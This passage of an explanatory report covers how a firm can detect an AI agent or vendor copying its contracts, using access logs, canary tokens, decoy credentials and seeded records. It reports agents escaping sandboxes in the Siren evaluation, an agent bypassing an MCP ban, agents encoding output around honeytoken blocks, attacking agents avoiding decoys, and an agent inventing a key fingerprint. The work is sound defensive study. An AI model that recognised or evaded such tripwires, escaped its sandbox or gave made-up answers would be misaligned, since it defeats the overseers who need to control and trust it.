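For a short job like this, the firm would do better to compare the log with the task. It can write down in advance which files the agent needs and when the work should end. If the agent opens payroll files, or rereads all 400 contracts a week after delivering the summary, the firm has good reason to ask the vendor why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a rerun after a crash.

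### Measured detection rates

Published results are hard to compare because researchers rarely have real logs that contain known thefts. Many use CERT, a collection of simulated office activity. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports cutting false alarms on CERT from about 80 a day to 6. Of the 76,622 user-days in the data (a user-day is one person's activity on one day), 966 were malicious. Even with the most precise configuration, only 22.5% of the flagged user-days were malicious. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) describes CERT as synthetic and notes that it predates large language models, although the first paper calls it a real enterprise dataset. Kantchelian and colleagues add that its simulated employees are too predictable, so false-alarm rates measured on CERT are probably too low.

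In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a larger simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with about 415,000 log events a day and 26 types of attack. Comparing each account's behaviour with its baseline detected 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, this method detected 7%. The best combination of methods detected 71% within the same limit.

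Copying a whole table, or a sudden spike in replication between sites, often left traces in only one log, and every method that stayed within the budget missed these cases. Canale then added a baseline for how much each account reads from each table at each hour of the day, and a similar one for replication. These found 29 of the 39 cases without adding any false alarms, whereas baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms over nightly backups. The hourly baselines are encouraging for monitoring agents that run on a schedule, although Canale designed them after seeing what the system had missed.

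These figures are best cases because the simulated company logs everything. One of the best methods found 97% of attacks of the types it had been tuned for, but only 30% of attacks of ten types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods detected the known intruders within budget only once.

Facade's test is more realistic, because it used Google's own logs. Fifteen employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. If analysts audited the ten most suspicious people each day, out of more than 100,000, they would find three or four of the fifteen, assuming they recognised an attacker whenever they audited one. That is 140 audits over the two weeks, of which only 2% or 3% would uncover an attacker. This is a good result for a company of Google's size, but at least eleven attackers would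 not be found.

### Why most alarms would be false

A detector can be right about nearly every session and still produce mostly false alarms, because theft is rare. Take an invented example in which a firm's agents run 10,000 sessions, and unauthorised copying happens in 5 of them. The detector catches 90% of the copying and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest sessions:

- real alarms: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
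- false alarms: 0.01 × 9,995 = about 100

The firm gets about 104 alerts, and about 4% of them are real. The table shows results for the same 10,000 sessions with other detectors, which are also invented.

| Copying detected | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 25% | 0.01% | 1.25 | 1 | 56% |
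| 1% | 1% | 0.05 | 100 | 0.05% |

Reducing false alarms increases the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the last few thefts does. If a detector caught all five thefts but still flagged 1% of honest sessions, that share would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. In practice, a stricter threshold also catches fewer thefts. In the third row, more than half of the alarms are real, but the detector misses most of the copying.

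The last row is the most relevant to a delegated agent. If the agent reads only what the task requires, the detector flags its session no more often when the vendor keeps the contracts than when it deletes them, so the firm cannot use an alarm to tell which happened.

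## How a canary token raises an alarm

A canary token can send an alert months after the data is copied, from a computer the firm doesn't know about, and it doesn't depend on the pattern of reads. But each kind of token sends an alert only if whoever holds the data takes a specific action.

### From decoy computers to Canarytokens

Honeytokens developed from honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to visit. In February 2003, in *HoneyTokens*, Spitzner told a honeypot mailing list about a proposal to apply the same idea to single items, such as documents, spreadsheets and web pages. Spitzner's longer Symantec article, *Honeytokens* (2003), credited the word to Augusto Paes de Barros and described the idea itself as much older. For example, map-making companies were said to add invented towns to catch competitors who copied their maps.

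One of Spitzner's examples is a false patient record in the name of John F. Kennedy. No hospital employee has a reason to open it, so anyone who does is probably snooping. The agent has to read the whole contract folder, so the firm needs a token there that sends an alert only when someone does more than read the file.

*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) described a system that automatically generated decoy tax forms and receipts. The decoys contained false logins that the researchers monitored. They also contained a beacon, which is hidden content that contacts a server when someone opens the file.

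The security company Thinkst later offered similar tokens to the public through a free service called Canarytokens. By September 2015, leonjza was taking the service's Word and PDF files apart to see how they worked (*canarytokens the maybe not so obvious*, 2015). A user picks a type of token and enters an email address and a reminder of where the token will go. The service then generates a file, link or key with a unique identifier. If someone sets off the token, the service emails the user the reminder and any details it has received.

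### A link or a remote image

The simplest token is a web address that appears nowhere else. The firm could put one in a decoy contract as a link labelled "supplier's price list". When someone clicks the link, their browser requests the page from Thinkst's server, and the request sets off the alarm. According to Thinkst's *Getting Started*, almost anything can follow the unique part of the address, so the link can end in a tempting name such as `passwords.zip`.

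An image can trigger the alarm without a click. A Word document can contain the web address of a picture instead of the picture itself, and Word requests the picture from that address when it displays the document. Bowen and colleagues used this method for Word files and a small JavaScript program for PDFs. The alarm typically records the time, the IP address that the request came from, and the user agent, a line of text in which the requesting program identifies itself.

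A beacon fires only if the software that opens the file fetches remote content or runs the script. Bowen and colleagues sent beacon files to people across the internet to open. Adobe's PDF reader set off the beacon in all 11 tests, and Word did so in six of the seven tests listed under its name. Apple's Preview, the Linux reader Evince, Google Docs and OpenOffice had one test each, and none sent a signal. In *MS Word Token*, Thinkst promises an alert from its Word token only when someone opens it in Microsoft Office on Windows or macOS.

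Even Word doesn't always fetch the picture. It opens files from the internet and other potentially unsafe places in a read-only mode called Protected View, as Microsoft's *What is Protected View?* explains. In this mode Word uses only what is in the file, according to Perficient's *How Microsoft Word Protected View Stops Information Leaks* (2018). A thief who downloads a decoy contract and reads it in Protected View won't set off the beacon.

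AI agents are even harder to detect, because they often don't open documents in Word. A modern Word file is a zip archive that keeps the text in one file and the addresses of remote images in another. Software that extracts only the text can read the first file and ignore the second. The vendor's agent could therefore read the whole decoy contract and save the text to its memory without contacting Thinkst's server.

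A visible link survives text extraction because it is part of the text, but it raises an alarm only if someone or something visits it. An agent with a web browser might visit it while checking a supplier's details. Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, warns that links cause the most false alarms of any token, because people click on them and indexing software fetches any address it finds.

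### A hostname

A token can also be just a hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the server. Before a program can contact a server by name, it has to look up the server's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends the name to a DNS resolver, often run by an employer or internet provider, and the resolver passes the query to the name server responsible for that name. Thinkst runs the name server for its DNS tokens, and the query sets off the alarm.

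The firm might plant the hostname as a database address in a false configuration file. A lookup of the name by the holder or the holder's software triggers the alarm, even if neither completes a connection. This makes the token useful on networks that block web requests to unfamiliar sites but still let DNS queries out.

A DNS alarm is less informative than a web alarm. It gives the IP address of the resolver rather than the visitor, as the blog tldrmalware (2016) points out. The resolver's address can still help locate someone who uses a virtual private network (VPN), because DNS queries often travel outside the VPN. If the query comes through a large public resolver, the firm may learn little more than the time of the query.

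A script that the firm controls can add information to the front of the hostname. According to Thinkst's *DNS Canarytoken*, a hostname can't exceed 253 bytes, which leaves room for about 125 bytes of data after encoding, enough for a username and a computer name but not a contract.

A DNS token, like a beacon, sends nothing if the software treats it as plain text. It also fails on a computer with no outside connection, such as one a careful thief uses to examine stolen files.

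### A cloud key that opens nothing

A cloud key is a pair of codes that a program uses to log in to a service such as AWS. Thinkst has offered decoy AWS keys since 2017. It creates them in its own AWS account and gives them no permissions, so a thief who tries one can't reach anything that belongs to the firm using the decoy. That firm saves the key in a text file with a suitable name, such as `credentials`.

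The alarm goes off only after someone sends AWS a request with the key, not when they open or copy this file. CloudTrail, the AWS audit service, records the attempt. In *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, Bourke and Grzelak (2018) describe the next steps in their own similar system. A program searches each new log file for any key on its list of decoys. When it finds one, it sends an alert with the note about where that key was planted, the source IP address, the user agent and the attempted action.

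The alert isn't immediate. According to Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, Amazon's logging can delay it by 2 to 30 minutes.

A few AWS requests also leave no CloudTrail record, which is a problem if a thief can use one to check a key. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) distinguishes unlogged requests that only confirm a key is valid from those that also reveal whose account it belongs to. The second kind is worse because it lets a thief recognise a Canarytoken without setting it off. Thinkst knew of no request that still allowed this in 2022, though a few had in the past.

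To close the gap, Thinkst compares CloudTrail with a second AWS record, the credential report, which shows when each key was last used. AWS generates this report at most once every four hours. It shows the service that the key's holder contacted, but not the exact action or the IP address. The firm would still learn the most important fact, that someone had tried the key.

Keys have worked well against intruders. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) reports that the software company Grafana discovered a breach through a Canarytoken. Thinkst argues that intruders have to try any AWS key they find, because it might give them control of the victim's systems. That is probably true of people who break into servers, but someone who only wants to know a supplier's prices is less likely to try a key. A careful intruder may also recognise the token, since researchers have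 catalogued the distinguishing features of tokens hosted by Thinkst. Zeltser suggests that organisations with a lot at stake run their own token servers.

For the contract folder, a key is clearly better than a beacon because an honest agent can read the key and has no need to use it. Honest agents do sometimes use a decoy key, however. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small language model the correct key for a task, but the model instead used a decoy key it found on a debugging page. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that security scanners can also set off a key's alarm, because some of them test the keys they find.

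### A false login or mailbox

A false login works like a cloud key, except that the data owner has to arrange to monitor the account. In Spitzner's example, a company plants an email that appears to come from the security help desk in its finance chief's mailbox. The email contains a username, a password and the address of a financial database, which is really a honeypot. An attempt to use the login shows that someone else has read the finance chief's mail. If every executive receives a different password, the password the intruder tries shows whose mail they read.

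The false account can also be at another company. Bowen and colleagues planted logins for real Gmail accounts, then ran scripts that checked each account's page for the times and IP addresses of its last five visits. The scripts raised an alarm if a visit came from any address other than theirs. They also raised one if they could not log in, since this suggested that a thief had changed the password.

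The researchers tested these decoys by posting logins for their own honeypots on web forums and chat channels. In the first week, 20 visitors arrived and five set off alarms. Three tried the Gmail logins, one changed a Gmail password and one tried a university login. The researchers also saw at least two attempts to copy decoy files to another computer, but they list no alarm for the copying itself.

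The figure of five out of 20 isn't a detection rate, because some of the visitors were probably only curious and would never try a stolen password, and the researchers couldn't tell how many. The test also couldn't measure how well beacons work, because the honeypots had no software that could open the documents.

One type of token that Thinkst offers is a unique email address, with no password. The firm could list it in a contract as the contact for an invented supplier. A thief who read the contract would set off the alarm only by writing to that address.

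### A decoy tool server

In June 2026, Thinkst released a token for AI agents that uses MCP, the standard that connects models to tools and data. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* explains that programming tools such as Claude Code and Cursor look for a configuration file, usually called `mcp.json`, that lists the tool servers an agent can use. The token is a false entry in that file.

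An agent that acts on the entry first connects to the server, which Thinkst runs, and fetches a list of tools. It may then call one of them, such as `fetch_kubeconfig`, which appears to provide access to a company's computing cluster. The owner chooses whether the connection or the tool call sets off the alarm. Thinkst recommends the connection for organisations that don't use MCP. For those that do, it recommends the tool call, because an ordinary agent may connect to every server on its list. The alarm records the agent's IP address, the MCP method and the name of any tool the agent called.

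The token can raise an alarm even when MCP is switched off. In Thinkst's demonstration, an organisation had disabled MCP for an agent in the code editor VS Code. The agent read the configuration file anyway, wrote its own commands to contact the server, and called a tool when the user asked it to. A firm that has banned MCP could therefore use the token to detect agents that get around the ban.

A decoy server can also work with a decoy credential. Zeltser describes a decoy server that records the agent's request, then usually replies with the error "Access denied. Incident logged." If the intruder later tries a planted credential, it sets off a second alarm. The owner can then see that an agent looked for secrets and that someone used what it found.

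This kind of token suits a delegated agent that works on source code, where configuration files are common. The contract agent would probably treat `mcp.json` as another text file without a renewal date.

Two more decoys followed in September 2026. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) introduced Agent Provocateur, a web service that a customer runs on its own network. When an agent finds it, the service offers to help with the agent's task, then asks questions such as what the agent plans to do next and which username it is running under. A second version asks similar questions through A2A, the protocol that agents use to delegate work to each other.

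Thinkst reports that agents set off these decoys 100% of the time in its own test networks, across a range of models, but it doesn't say how many runs it did. The agents' answers are less reliable than the alarm. When Thinkst asked one agent for the fingerprint of an encryption key on its computer, the agent invented the fingerprint. Thinkst also warns that intruders could learn to recognise the decoys, and tells customers not to run these decoys on the same device as ones that imitate real services.

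These decoys detect agents that explore a network. The contract agent fetches files through the storage service's API, so it might never come across one. A decoy on the firm's network also can't detect what happens to a copy on the vendor's servers.

Thinkst's Word and Excel tokens can optionally include text that triggers a model's safety rules, so that an agent reading the document refuses to continue. Thinkst presents this as a way to disrupt attacks, and the added text doesn't itself send an alert. The company doubts this will work for long, because serious attackers will use models without such rules. In the contract folder, the text could also stop the honest agent from finishing the summary.

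### The Bedrock credential thefts of 2026

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that thieves took dozens of decoy AWS credentials from a small group of honeypots in August and September 2026 and tried to use them almost immediately. The honeypots, which hrbrmstr runs with Glenn Thorpe, offered files named `.env`, where programmers often store passwords and keys. The credentials in these files came from Tracebit, another company that makes decoys, and belonged to an AWS role with a policy that denied almost every request.

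On 29 August a machine in Tokyo downloaded 17 sets of credentials. The honeypot's log recorded the machine's IP address and the files it requested. Within ten seconds, the same machine used the credentials to make 19 requests to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. It tried to run Nova Micro, Amazon's cheapest model, perhaps only to check whether the credentials worked. AWS refused every request, and the attempts set off Tracebit's alarm.

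The honeypot's log showed that the machine had read the credentials file, but the log would have looked the same if the thief had thrown the credentials away. Tracebit's alarm showed that someone had used them. Neither record showed where the thief stored them, although the thief must have kept them for at least a few seconds.

The same script ran from six Google Cloud machines over six days. It searched for the files where Claude, Cursor and other AI tools store their keys, and disguised its requests with dozens or hundreds of false user agents. The post reports 53 stolen credentials in its summary and 52 in its main text. It gives the ten-second interval for only two of the thefts, so the others may have been slower.

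A separate group made 34 requests in one second, mostly to check how many emails and text messages the stolen account could send. The requests came from different IP addresses than the ones that had downloaded the credentials, so comparing addresses alone would not have linked them. But the honeypots issued new credentials at each download, so investigators could use the credentials to link a theft to a later use.

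On 3 September, hrbrmstr learned of a credential theft only because the token raised an alarm. A machine in Brussels tried the credential on Bedrock ten seconds after taking it, but the machine never appeared in the honeypots' logs, whose last entry was from twenty minutes earlier.

hrbrmstr argues that such an alarm arrives before the thief has finished. That depends on the service. With Thinkst's delay of 2 to 30 minutes, the Tokyo machine would have made all its requests before the owner heard of the first. In the contract case speed matters less, since the firm mainly wants to know that a copy exists.

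### Why silence proves little

The thieves in the Bedrock case were looking for keys, so they tried the ones they found. But a competitor who wanted the firm's prices could read all 400 stolen contracts and ignore any key among them. The table shows which tokens would set off an alarm in several situations if the firm had planted all of them in the folder.

| What happens to the planted files | Link, remote image or hostname | Cloud key or false login | Decoy tool server |
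|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software extracts the text | No, unless the agent follows a link | No, unless the agent tries the login | No, unless the agent contacts the server |
| The vendor keeps the files in a backup | No | No | No |
| Someone opens the original decoy in Word | Yes for a remote image, except in Protected View | No | No |
| A thief tries every credential | No | Yes | Only if the thief contacts the server |
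| A coding agent loads the folder as a project | Possibly, if it follows a link | No, unless the agent tries the login | Yes, if it connects and the owner chose that setting |

The second row matters most to a data owner worried about retention, because a vendor that only stores the contracts triggers none of these tokens.

How much the firm should infer from silence depends on how likely an alarm would have been. Let p be the firm's estimate, before it checks for alarms, of the chance that someone holds an unauthorised copy. Let s be the chance that such a copy would have set off an alarm by now. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the chance that a copy exists despite the silence is:

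P(copy | no alarm) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose the initial chance of a copy, p, is 10%. If the chance that a copy triggers an alarm, s, is 95%, the absence of an alarm reduces the chance of a copy to about 0.6%. If s is 5%, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. For a vendor that stores text in a backup and never looks at it, s is practically zero, and the firm learns almost nothing from a year without an alarm.

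Published tests show that s can vary widely, even among attackers who want credentials. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, a small model had to export protected records from a test server. In both sessions with decoys, the model ignored them all, found a real key that Ghifiardi had deliberately left exposed, and exported the records in six requests without setting off an alarm. In a later experiment, Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a decoy. A different model used the decoy in 19 of 20 sessions, but Ghifiardi had told it which pages to visit.

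Tracebit's *Context Bomb canaries and AI posture* reports better results from a larger test of 951 simulated attacks on an AWS environment. Of the agents that gained administrator rights, 95.9% touched a canary before their first critical action. This is strong evidence that canaries can detect an agent exploring a cloud account, even allowing for Tracebit's interest in selling them. Reading a folder the agent is allowed to read is quite different from exploring an account, so the firm can't use 95.9% as its value for s.

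Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking agents skip computers they suspect are honeypots. In *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Tracebit planted a false security report that described real targets as canaries. Four of the models it tested reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Agents that give up real targets to avoid an alarm might also leave real canaries alone. Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive, so a token that catches most intruding agents today may catch fewer later.

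## Where to plant canaries when the agent is allowed to read

Canary tokens normally catch people who have no legitimate reason to touch them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) relied on this idea in its first guidance on decoys, issued in September 2026. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA treats any interaction with a honeytoken as a strong sign of unauthorised activity.

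The firm can't treat every access to a decoy in the contract folder as hostile, because an honest agent has to open every file there. Otherwise, every honest vendor would set off an alarm on the first afternoon.

The firm can put tokens where the task gives the agent no reason to go, and treat any read as a warning. It can also put false records among the contracts the agent is allowed to read, ignore reads of those records, and wait for someone to use one.

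| | Token outside the agent's scope | Seeded record inside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A false payroll file elsewhere on the shared drive | A contract with an invented supplier, in the contract folder |
| What sets off the alarm | Someone reads the file | Someone acts on the record, for instance by writing to the supplier |
| What an alarm suggests | The agent, or someone using its credential, went beyond the task | Someone kept the record or passed it on |
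| When it misses copying | The vendor keeps the contracts but the agent stays in the folder | Nobody uses the copy |
| Main cost | Some false alarms from software that opens files automatically | Errors in the agent's results, and innocent use of the record |

### Tokens outside the scope

An agent's scope is what its task requires, which is often much less than its credential allows. If the credential opens a shared drive of 12,000 files and the task concerns 400 contracts, this kind of token belongs among the other 11,600 files. A token in a folder that the credential can't open is less useful, because the storage system would stop the agent from reading it.

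CISA wrote its guidance for organisations worried about intruders, but several of its examples would work here. *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026) lists a bogus spreadsheet named `Project_Metrics.xlsx` on a monitored shared drive, decoy folders on executives' desktops, and administrator passwords that nobody should use. CISA also describes "breadcrumbs", such as a mention in a document, that lead an intruder towards a decoy. Breadcrumbs are a bad idea in the contract folder. If a contract refers to a price schedule in another folder, a careful agent might look there, and the firm would have lured it out of scope.

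CISA advises that an effective tripwire should reflect known threats, differ from normal behaviour, be detectable with existing monitoring and have a clear response attached. A read of a decoy payroll file using the contract agent's credential meets these conditions fairly easily. The read happens on the firm's own storage system, so the firm can set an alert on its access log and doesn't need the vendor's software to fetch an image or look up a hostname. A read of a decoy inside the contract folder fails the second condition because the agent normally reads that folder.

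Zeltser recommends placing tokens where attackers expect to find something valuable but legitimate users rarely look. *Honeypots for AI Agents* applies similar reasoning to agents, including ones someone has tampered with. It describes accessing resources that nobody directed the agent to use as the telling behaviour.

The firm therefore has to be clear about what it told the agent to use. An instruction to "review our contracts" could reasonably cover a folder called `Contracts_old`, so a token there might only catch a diligent agent. A payroll file is a better choice because no sensible reading of the task includes it. The alert should also be tied to the vendor's credential, since indexing and retention software may open the decoy too.

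Once the vendor has delivered its summary, the contract folder is out of scope too, so a decoy contract added the next day would catch any later read made with the vendor's credential. But the firm would have to leave the credential active, and most firms would be safer revoking it.

### Two tests of agents out of bounds

Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes a way to stop an agent that has read a token outside its scope. Pogorelec's *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (2026) explains how it works. A business customer registers a random string with Anthropic and plants it somewhere an agent shouldn't go, such as a directory outside its working area. If the agent reads the string, its software normally includes it in the next prompt to the model. A check called an inference hook scans each prompt before it reaches the model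 and returns an error if it finds the string.

Anthropic tested the idea on recorded sessions from the Siren evaluation, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The sandbox has a deliberate weakness, and something outside the sandbox would help the model finish the task. Siren has more than 1,700 such scenarios, and each sandbox runs inside a more secure virtual machine with no internet access.

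The researchers counted an escape when the agent set off a tripwire outside the sandbox. They then replayed the sessions to see how often a honeytoken would have appeared in the material sent to the model. Of 1,753 sessions, 1,294 included an escape, and honeytokens would have blocked a request in 1,209 (93%) of these. In 11 of the 1,209, the model had already received the secret.

This is a high rate for such a simple method, but it comes from a replay in which no agent could react to the block. Anthropic's researchers warn that a model whose subagents (helper agents it starts) keep failing may try to get around the error, for example by encoding their output. The sessions also don't show how often agents leave a sandbox in ordinary work. About 74% of the sessions included an escape, whereas O’Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a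 third of cases, even in scenarios designed to tempt them.

The firm with the contracts couldn't easily use this system on the vendor's agent. Each customer's strings apply only to that customer's own traffic, so the vendor would have to register the firm's strings and would then know them. The system is better suited to agents that a company runs itself. Even then, it wouldn't work inside the scope, because a registered string in one of the contracts would block an honest agent as soon as it read that file. An attacker who learned the string could also block the agent deliberately by sending the company documents that contained it, until the company replaced the string.

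The other test used agents that were attacking from the start. ARTEX is a framework that lets an attacker give a goal to a team of AI agents, and Google's incident responders have seen criminals use it to explore cloud accounts. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (November 2026) describes 59 runs of an ARTEX variant in a replica of an AWS environment. The agents started with limited permissions and ran on six models.

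The agents touched a canary in all 59 runs. The median time to the first touch was under five minutes for five of the models and 12 minutes 36 seconds for the sixth, GPT-6 Astra. Agents reached an objective in 11 of the runs, with a median time of between 12 and 48 minutes depending on the model, so a defender would usually have had some time to respond. Tracebit sells canaries and designed the environment, which is a reason for caution. Even at face value, 59 successes in 59 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 95%.

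Both tests measure whether an agent reads out of bounds, so the 93% and 59 out of 59 results don't show how well tokens detect copying or retention of data the agent is allowed to read. Tracebit points out that a wide search makes an agent more likely to run into a decoy. A contract agent that opens only the contracts won't touch any of these tokens, even if the vendor keeps every page. Future models may also get better at recognising or avoiding decoys.

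### Seeded records inside the scope

To detect copying of the contracts themselves, the firm needs false records that the agent is supposed to read. These should trigger an alert only if someone acts on them later, not when the vendor's software opens, converts, indexes or summarises them. That rules out remote images and links, which legitimate software may fetch. The firm could instead register a domain for an invented supplier, put an email address at that domain in the false contract, and monitor the mailbox.

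Suppose the firm invents 20 suppliers and writes a contract for each, with an email address for the supplier. The agent reads 420 files, the vendor delivers its summary, and no one writes to those addresses. Eight months later, a stranger emails one of the invented suppliers and asks for the price in the firm's contract. The supplier exists only in the folder, so the stranger probably got the information from a copy of the contract.

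A seed like this still works after the vendor has converted the contract to plain text or translated it, as long as the email address survives. An extract may omit the address if, for example, the agent's notes list valuable data such as suppliers, prices and end dates but leave out contact details. The firm can reduce this risk by giving the supplier a distinctive name and a simple website on the same domain as the email address, so that anyone who has only the name can search for the supplier and find an address to write to.

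The firm can also plant a decoy cloud key or login. Since it doesn't know who might end up with a copy, it makes sense to plant bait both for intruders who collect credentials and for people who want its commercial information.

### Keeping seeds out of the results

Invented contracts can make the agent's answer wrong. If eight of the 20 invented contracts renew automatically, the agent will report eight renewals that don't exist, and the firm will have to remove them.

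Lists are easy to correct. The firm keeps its own record of the seeds and deletes their rows. It can also correct counts, totals and averages, because it knows what the seeds contain. Say the agent reports an average contract value of £51,429 across 420 files, and the 20 seeds have an average value of £80,000. The average for the real contracts is then:

(420 × £51,429 − 20 × £80,000) / 400 = £50,000

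This doesn't work for a median, a ranking of the ten riskiest contracts, or a sentence such as "most suppliers cap their liability at one year's fees". For these, the firm should ask the agent for a table with one row per contract, delete the seeds and work out the answer itself, though that means redoing part of the work it had delegated.

The firm has to remove the seeds after the work comes back. Having the vendor's agent skip them would be simpler, but giving it a list of records to skip would tell the vendor which records were false. Zeltser suggests something similar for a decoy tool server, where the owner configures their own agent not to connect, so that only an intruder's agent will. That works because the owner trusts the agent.

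Another option is to make the seeds dull, with no automatic renewal and standard liability terms, so that they hardly affect the answer. But dull contracts may be less likely to be copied. An agent that saves notes only on unusual contracts would leave them out, and a thief looking for good prices would ignore them.

False records do more damage when the agent acts on what it reads. An agent that sends renewal notices will write to the invented suppliers, and one that pays invoices might try to pay them. False records planted for such an agent shouldn't contain bank details or anything else that could trigger a payment.

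Seeds can also mislead the firm's own staff. An employee might rely on an attractive price from an invented contract in a negotiation. For a one-off job, the firm can avoid this by giving the vendor a separate copy of the folder and adding the seeds only there. It could also put different seeds in each vendor's copy to help show whose copy leaked. Separate copies aren't practical for an agent that works in a live mailbox or customer database, where staff and agent see the same records.

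### Innocent use of a planted contact

An invented supplier can receive messages even when nobody has stolen data. The agent might write to confirm a renewal date, an employee might ask for a quote, or a program that collects addresses from documents might add the supplier to a mailing list.

The firm can rule out some explanations for mail to the planted addresses in advance. It can tell the vendor that the agent must not contact anyone named in the contracts, so that a message from the agent during the task would at least breach its instructions. It can also have its mail system intercept messages from its own staff to the planted addresses, so that it mainly has outside senders to investigate. The addresses should be hard to guess, because spammers send mail to common ones such as `info@` at any domain they find.

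Canaries are harder to place when the agent's job is to write to customers. If the agent sends mail through the firm's system, the firm can hold back messages to invented customers and deliver the rest. If it sends mail from the vendor's servers, a message to an invented customer may mean only that the agent did its job. The firm could then seed something the job doesn't use, such as a second contact who appears only in a note about an old complaint.

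### How likely seeds are to reveal a copy

The chance of an alarm depends on how much someone copies, how likely they are to use it, and how many seeds the firm has planted. Let f be the fraction of the records that someone copies, q the chance that a copied seed is later used in a way the firm can observe, and m the number of seeds. If the copied records are a random selection, any one seed has a chance f of being among them. The chance that it is both copied and used is f × q, so the chance that it stays silent is 1 − fq. If the seeds behave independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − fq) multiplied by itself m times. The chance of at least one alarm is therefore:

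P = 1 − (1 − f q)^m

The table gives the results for 20 seeds.

| Fraction copied (f) | Chance that a copied seed is used (q) | Chance of an alarm (P) | Possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 88% | A thief takes a tenth of the contracts and writes to every supplier in them |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% | A thief takes a tenth of the contracts and writes to one supplier in 20 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 64% | A thief takes the whole folder and writes to one supplier in 20 |
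| 1 | 0 | 0% | The vendor keeps the whole folder in a backup that nobody opens |

Seeds are thus quite good at revealing a large copy when someone uses even a little of it, but bad at revealing a small copy that someone uses sparingly. Adding more seeds soon becomes impractical. To have a 95% chance of an alarm in the second row, the firm would need about 600 invented contracts, which is more than it has real ones. It would need 59 in the third row, and no number of seeds would help in the last row.

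The formula assumes that each seed is copied or used independently of the others. The firm can make copying roughly independent by scattering the seeds through the folder. If all 20 invented suppliers had names beginning with A, a vendor that kept one alphabetical batch would have all of them or none.

It is much less safe to assume that seeds are used independently of one another. Someone who obtains a supplier list may well write to everybody on it or to nobody. Suppose they have a 5% chance of writing to everybody and otherwise never use the list. Each seed still has a 5% chance of use, but the chance that a complete copy triggers an alarm is also 5%, not 64%, however many seeds the firm plants. Real behaviour is probably in between, so the firm should regard 64% as a ceiling.

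The firm can also use P as s, the chance of an alarm, when it works out how much the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of an unauthorised copy. If that probability starts at 10% and the seeds have a 64% chance of revealing a copy, silence lowers it to about 4%. The result depends on q, which the firm will usually have to guess.

The same arithmetic applies to innocent use. If each seed has a 0.5% chance of attracting an innocent message, 20 seeds have about a 10% chance of attracting at least one, which is as high as the chance of catching the thief in the second row of the table. Adding seeds raises both chances, so reducing innocent use may help the firm more than planting another 20 contracts.

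### Making seeds believable

Anyone who recognises a seed is unlikely to use it, so a more believable seed should have a higher q. Weinberg (2026) tested PHANTOM, a program that builds decoy credentials and configuration files from an organisation's own domain, service names and naming habits. For an invented payments company called Payflow, PHANTOM would give a decoy AWS key a user name like `payflow_payments_api_deploy`, where a template might use `admin`.

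Weinberg scored each decoy from 0 to 1 on a weighted mix of correct format, fit with the organisation, statistical realism and human acceptance. PHANTOM's decoys averaged 0.778 and template decoys averaged 0.576. The two methods were almost equal on format (0.876 and 0.842), but PHANTOM scored much higher on fit with the organisation (0.705 and 0.396). In simulations of three kinds of scanning software, the average chance of detection was 13% for PHANTOM's decoys and 39% for template decoys.

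The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. There were only 32 decoys per method, and no people judged them. The "human acceptance" reported in the paper, 100% for PHANTOM and 6.2% for templates, is the share of decoys whose believability score reached 0.65. That score also rises for names taken from the organisation and falls for generic ones such as `example.com`, which is how the two methods differ. A high score for PHANTOM was close to guaranteed, and the test doesn't show that a thief would be more likely to use its decoys.

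The general advice still seems sound, and Zeltser also recommends surrounding a token with realistic content and plausible neighbours. PHANTOM's decoys were all credentials or configuration files, but an invented contract can follow the same principle. It should use the firm's usual numbering, governing law and price range, and include the odd amendment or missing date if the real contracts do. Outside checks are harder to pass because a vendor or thief who looks up the invented supplier in a company register won't find it.

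Inside the scope, a more convincing invented supplier is also more likely to mislead employees, who may write to it or use its prices in a budget. The firm will depend on its list of seeds to identify the invented records, possibly years later, and should store the list where the agent's credential can't reach it.

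## What an alarm proves, and the two million seeded prompts of 2026

If a token in the contract folder raises an alarm, the firm knows only that something has used the token. It doesn't know whether this was a thief, the vendor or a link checker, or whether anyone still has the contracts. The best public evidence on how much an alarm can prove comes from the security company Dragos, which planted tokens in nearly two million prompts in 2026 and received very different kinds of alarms.

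### How Dragos planted the tokens

From July to November, Dragos sent widely used AI services prompts containing links and credentials that appeared nowhere else, including AWS keys, hostnames and passwords. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the AWS keys were real and belonged to empty accounts with full logging, so Dragos could record what a thief did after trying one. Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, published the results on 19 November.

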